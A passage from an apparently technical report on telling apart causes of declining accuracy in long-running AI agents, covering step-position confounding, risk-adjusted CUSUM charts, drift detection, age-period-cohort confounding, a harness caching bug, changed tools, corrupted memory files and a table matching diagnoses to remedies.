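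The false finding disappears when the company compares early steps with early steps and late steps with late steps, because accuracy did not change in either group. The formula for splitting a change gives the same result if step position replaces the input, with the new mix of positions accounting for the whole 6-point fall. To get a single adjusted figure, the company can weight the autumn accuracies by the spring shares of early and late steps, which gives 92% again.

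Pooling can also hide a real decline. If accuracy at late steps fell from 80% to 70% while their share of all steps fell from 20% to 12%, overall accuracy would still be 92%.

Users do seem to be assigning larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This doesn't establish that runs are getting longer. Daily runtime at the 99th percentile also rose, by about 50% among individual users, but that figure adds up the time of all the agents a user runs, and some people run several at once. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the median time an agent worked per turn was fairly stable from January to September 2026.

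Even when the median run length is stable, a few long runs can contribute most of the late steps. If nine tasks in ten take 50 steps and the tenth takes 800, 60% of all steps come after step 50, although the median task ends there.

### Adjusting for position

Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgery. An ordinary CUSUM chart may raise an alarm because a surgeon has started operating on sicker patients, as *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* points out. A risk-adjusted chart therefore compares each outcome with that patient's own expected risk. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, gives the score for one operation as

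W = y · ln Q − ln(1 − p + Q·p)

Here p is the patient's expected chance of dying, y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and Q is the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect. For an agent, p can be the expected chance of an error at each position, and y is 1 for an error. With Q = 2, the scores are:

| | Expected error rate | Score for an error | Score for a correct step | Average score if nothing has changed |
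|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step | 5% | 0.64 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Late step | 20% | 0.51 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

A late error adds less to the total than an early one because it is less surprising. If accuracy at each position stays the same, the average score is negative whatever the share of late steps, so longer tasks don't steadily raise the total.

The adjustment isn't perfect. Wittenberg examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart operations at a British hospital and found that a change in the mix of patients sometimes almost doubled the number of false alarms, even on a risk-adjusted chart. False alarms were generally more common when the average risk was lower. The company should therefore recalibrate the threshold when the lengths of its tasks change substantially.

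*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives a more general method. Its detector allows the distribution of one variable, such as the time of day, to change and raises an alarm only for differences that variable doesn't explain. (The paper calls this variable "context", a word this report uses for what the model receives.) The permutation test reassigns the labels "old" and "new" according to how likely an observation with that value of the variable is to be new, rather than purely at random. If the variable is step position and the new tasks are longer, a late step is more likely to be labelled "new", so the shuffled data keep the difference in task length.

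The method works only for steps that tasks reached in both periods. If no task in spring went beyond step 62, the company has nothing to compare with step 100 in autumn, and grouping steps 62 and 100 together as "late" hides the gap. For steps beyond 62, the company needs the test with and without history.

Steps at the same position in different episodes may also differ in difficulty. Step 60 may be the final check in a short task and the middle of the programming in a long one. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several rounds, reports lower scores on longer tasks but cautions that these tasks also differ in content. The company should therefore compare similar kinds of steps at each position, though dividing the data this finely loses much of the statistical power gained by pooling episodes.

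### One very long run

All these comparisons need more than one episode or a second copy of the agent. A company that has only the log of one long run faces a problem that sociologists and epidemiologists know well. People's health may depend on their age, on the current year and on when they were born, but age is always the current year minus the year of birth. For an agent, if d is the date, s the start date and a the time since the start, then

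d = s + a

Suppose the error rate depends on all three in a straight line:

error rate = μ + α·a + β·d + γ·s

Here α is the effect of time in the run, β the effect of the date and γ the effect of the start date. Because a − d + s is always zero, we can add any number ν to α, subtract it from β and add it to γ without changing any predicted error rate. More data of the same kind would not help. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, stress that following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem, although many researchers assume it does. In a single run, the start date never changes, so we can estimate only the sum α + β from the log.

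Additional runs with staggered starts provide more information:

| Comparison | What it measures | Example, in percentage points per week |
|---|---|---|
| One run as time passes | α + β | 1.0 |
| Two runs on the same date, one started a week earlier | α − γ | 0.6 |
| Two runs of the same age, a week apart | β + γ | 0.4 |

If the start date has no effect of its own (γ = 0), time in the run adds 0.6 points a week (α) and the date adds 0.4 (β). But α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 fit the same figures equally well. The bottom row adds no information because it is the top row minus the middle one. Staggered starts can therefore separate the effects only with an added assumption about γ.

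The assumption that start date doesn't matter is much easier to justify for agents than for people. Demographers can't give people born in 1950 and 1990 the same childhood. An agent's start date might matter because later runs load a different memory file or receive harder work, but a company can prevent this by starting each agent with the same instructions and memory and assigning the invoices at random.

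Resets and repeated probes provide the same kind of comparison, since a reset changes the step position but not the date, and repeated probes change the date but not the step position. If the ledger agent makes fewer errors on the day of a reset, the month can't explain the improvement, but that day's invoices may have been easy. A better test copies the agent, resets only one copy with an accurate record of the current balance, and gives both copies the same next 50 invoices.

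Sudden changes are easier to attribute than gradual ones if there are several runs. Fosse and Winship explain that only the straight-line parts of the three effects cannot be separated. If errors jump on the tenth of the month in runs of every age, something changed on that date. If they jump at step 200 whatever the date, compaction may be the cause. With only a single run that reaches step 200 on the tenth, either could be the cause.

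The equation uses elapsed time, which matches the number of steps only if the agent works at a steady pace. If the agent is idle for a week, the date advances but the transcript doesn't grow. An uneven pace therefore provides a little extra evidence about which kind of change has occurred, but a pause may also cause a fault, as one did in Claude Code.

### The caching bug

Judged by the table, the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour would have looked like within-episode degradation. Even comparing sessions at the same step before and after the change that introduced it could have missed the bug, because the average would include many sessions without a long pause.

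The most informative test would have been to replay one session, including the pause, on both the old and the new version of Claude Code. Only the new version would have kept losing its reasoning. That result would have identified a harness change, which is remedied by rolling back or fixing the code. Restarting the session helps only until the next long pause.

Anthropic had to separate the effects of this bug from those of two other changes. It explains that each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. One of the other changes, the instruction to write less, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Removing one line while keeping everything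 else fixed is a good way to test a harness, but the result still depends on which evaluations someone runs.

### A tool that changes during a run

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a calendar service renamed a field while the agent was working, and the agent kept using the old name. A direct probe would show no change because the model is the same. An archived copy would also do well in a new context if the documentation was complete. The agent would fail only with its old history, so the table would seem to indicate within-episode degradation.

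Xu and colleagues ruled this out with runs of the same length in which the tool stayed the same. The agent failed because the world had changed and its history predated the change. A simple first check is to save the tool's definition at the start of each run and compare it with the current one. This would catch the renamed field, but not a change in what the numbers in that field mean.

If the documentation is complete, the remedy is to reset the agent or have it reread the documentation, and to correct any saved notes. Rolling back the model would not help, and retraining it just to correct a name would be needlessly expensive.

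### A corrupted memory file

Suppose that in May the ledger agent saves a note that a supplier bills in dollars, when it bills in euros. The harness loads the note into the context of every later episode, so the agent gets this supplier's invoices wrong from step 1, and starting a new context doesn't help. The company might well blame the errors on a new model or a new kind of invoice.

Two further tests rule these out. A direct probe shows no change in the model, and the agent handles the same invoice correctly when someone runs it with the memory file from April. Restoring that file would fix the problem but would also discard every useful note added since then, so it is better to correct the one bad note if someone can find it.

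Sometimes an agent gets a fact wrong even though its memory contains the right one. When the whole memory is loaded into the context without a search, Zhu and colleagues check whether the right value is in the text. If it is missing, the fault arose when the agent wrote the memory, and someone has to recover the fact from the history. If it is present, restoring the file won't help, and the company should make the memory shorter or clearer. Zhu and colleagues caution that such tests show where the failure probably occurred but don't prove its cause.

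### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What would not fix it |
|---|---|---|
| New approval rule | Update the instructions | Resetting the agent |
| New kinds of invoice that the agent handles badly | Retrain the model, or send these invoices to a person | Resetting the agent |
| New weights or serving software | Roll back, or adapt the harness to the new model | Resetting the agent |
| Faulty harness | Roll back or fix the code | Retraining the model |
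| Wrong or missing note in memory | Correct or restore the memory | Resetting only the transcript |
| Within-episode degradation | Reset with an accurate record of the task's state | Rolling back to a system that declines in the same way |
| Longer tasks, with the same accuracy at each position | Reset more often or split the tasks | Looking for a recent change in the model |

The company can start with the quickest tests. Within a day, it can sort its existing logs by step position and send a few probes. If these don't show which kind of change occurred, it can try late questions with and without history. It can use the archived copy last, because someone has to maintain it and mark the recent tasks. If the agent is making serious mistakes, a reset may be worth trying earlier, but the company should save the transcript and memory first because the reset may remove both the fault and the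 evidence of its cause.

After the repair, the company should repeat the comparison that identified the problem, since a lower error rate the following week may only mean the invoices were easier. Any drift detector also needs a new reference period if the repair changed what counts as normal. Xie notes that old calibration guarantees may no longer hold after such a change, so the company has to check more of the agent's work by hand until it has enough new data.
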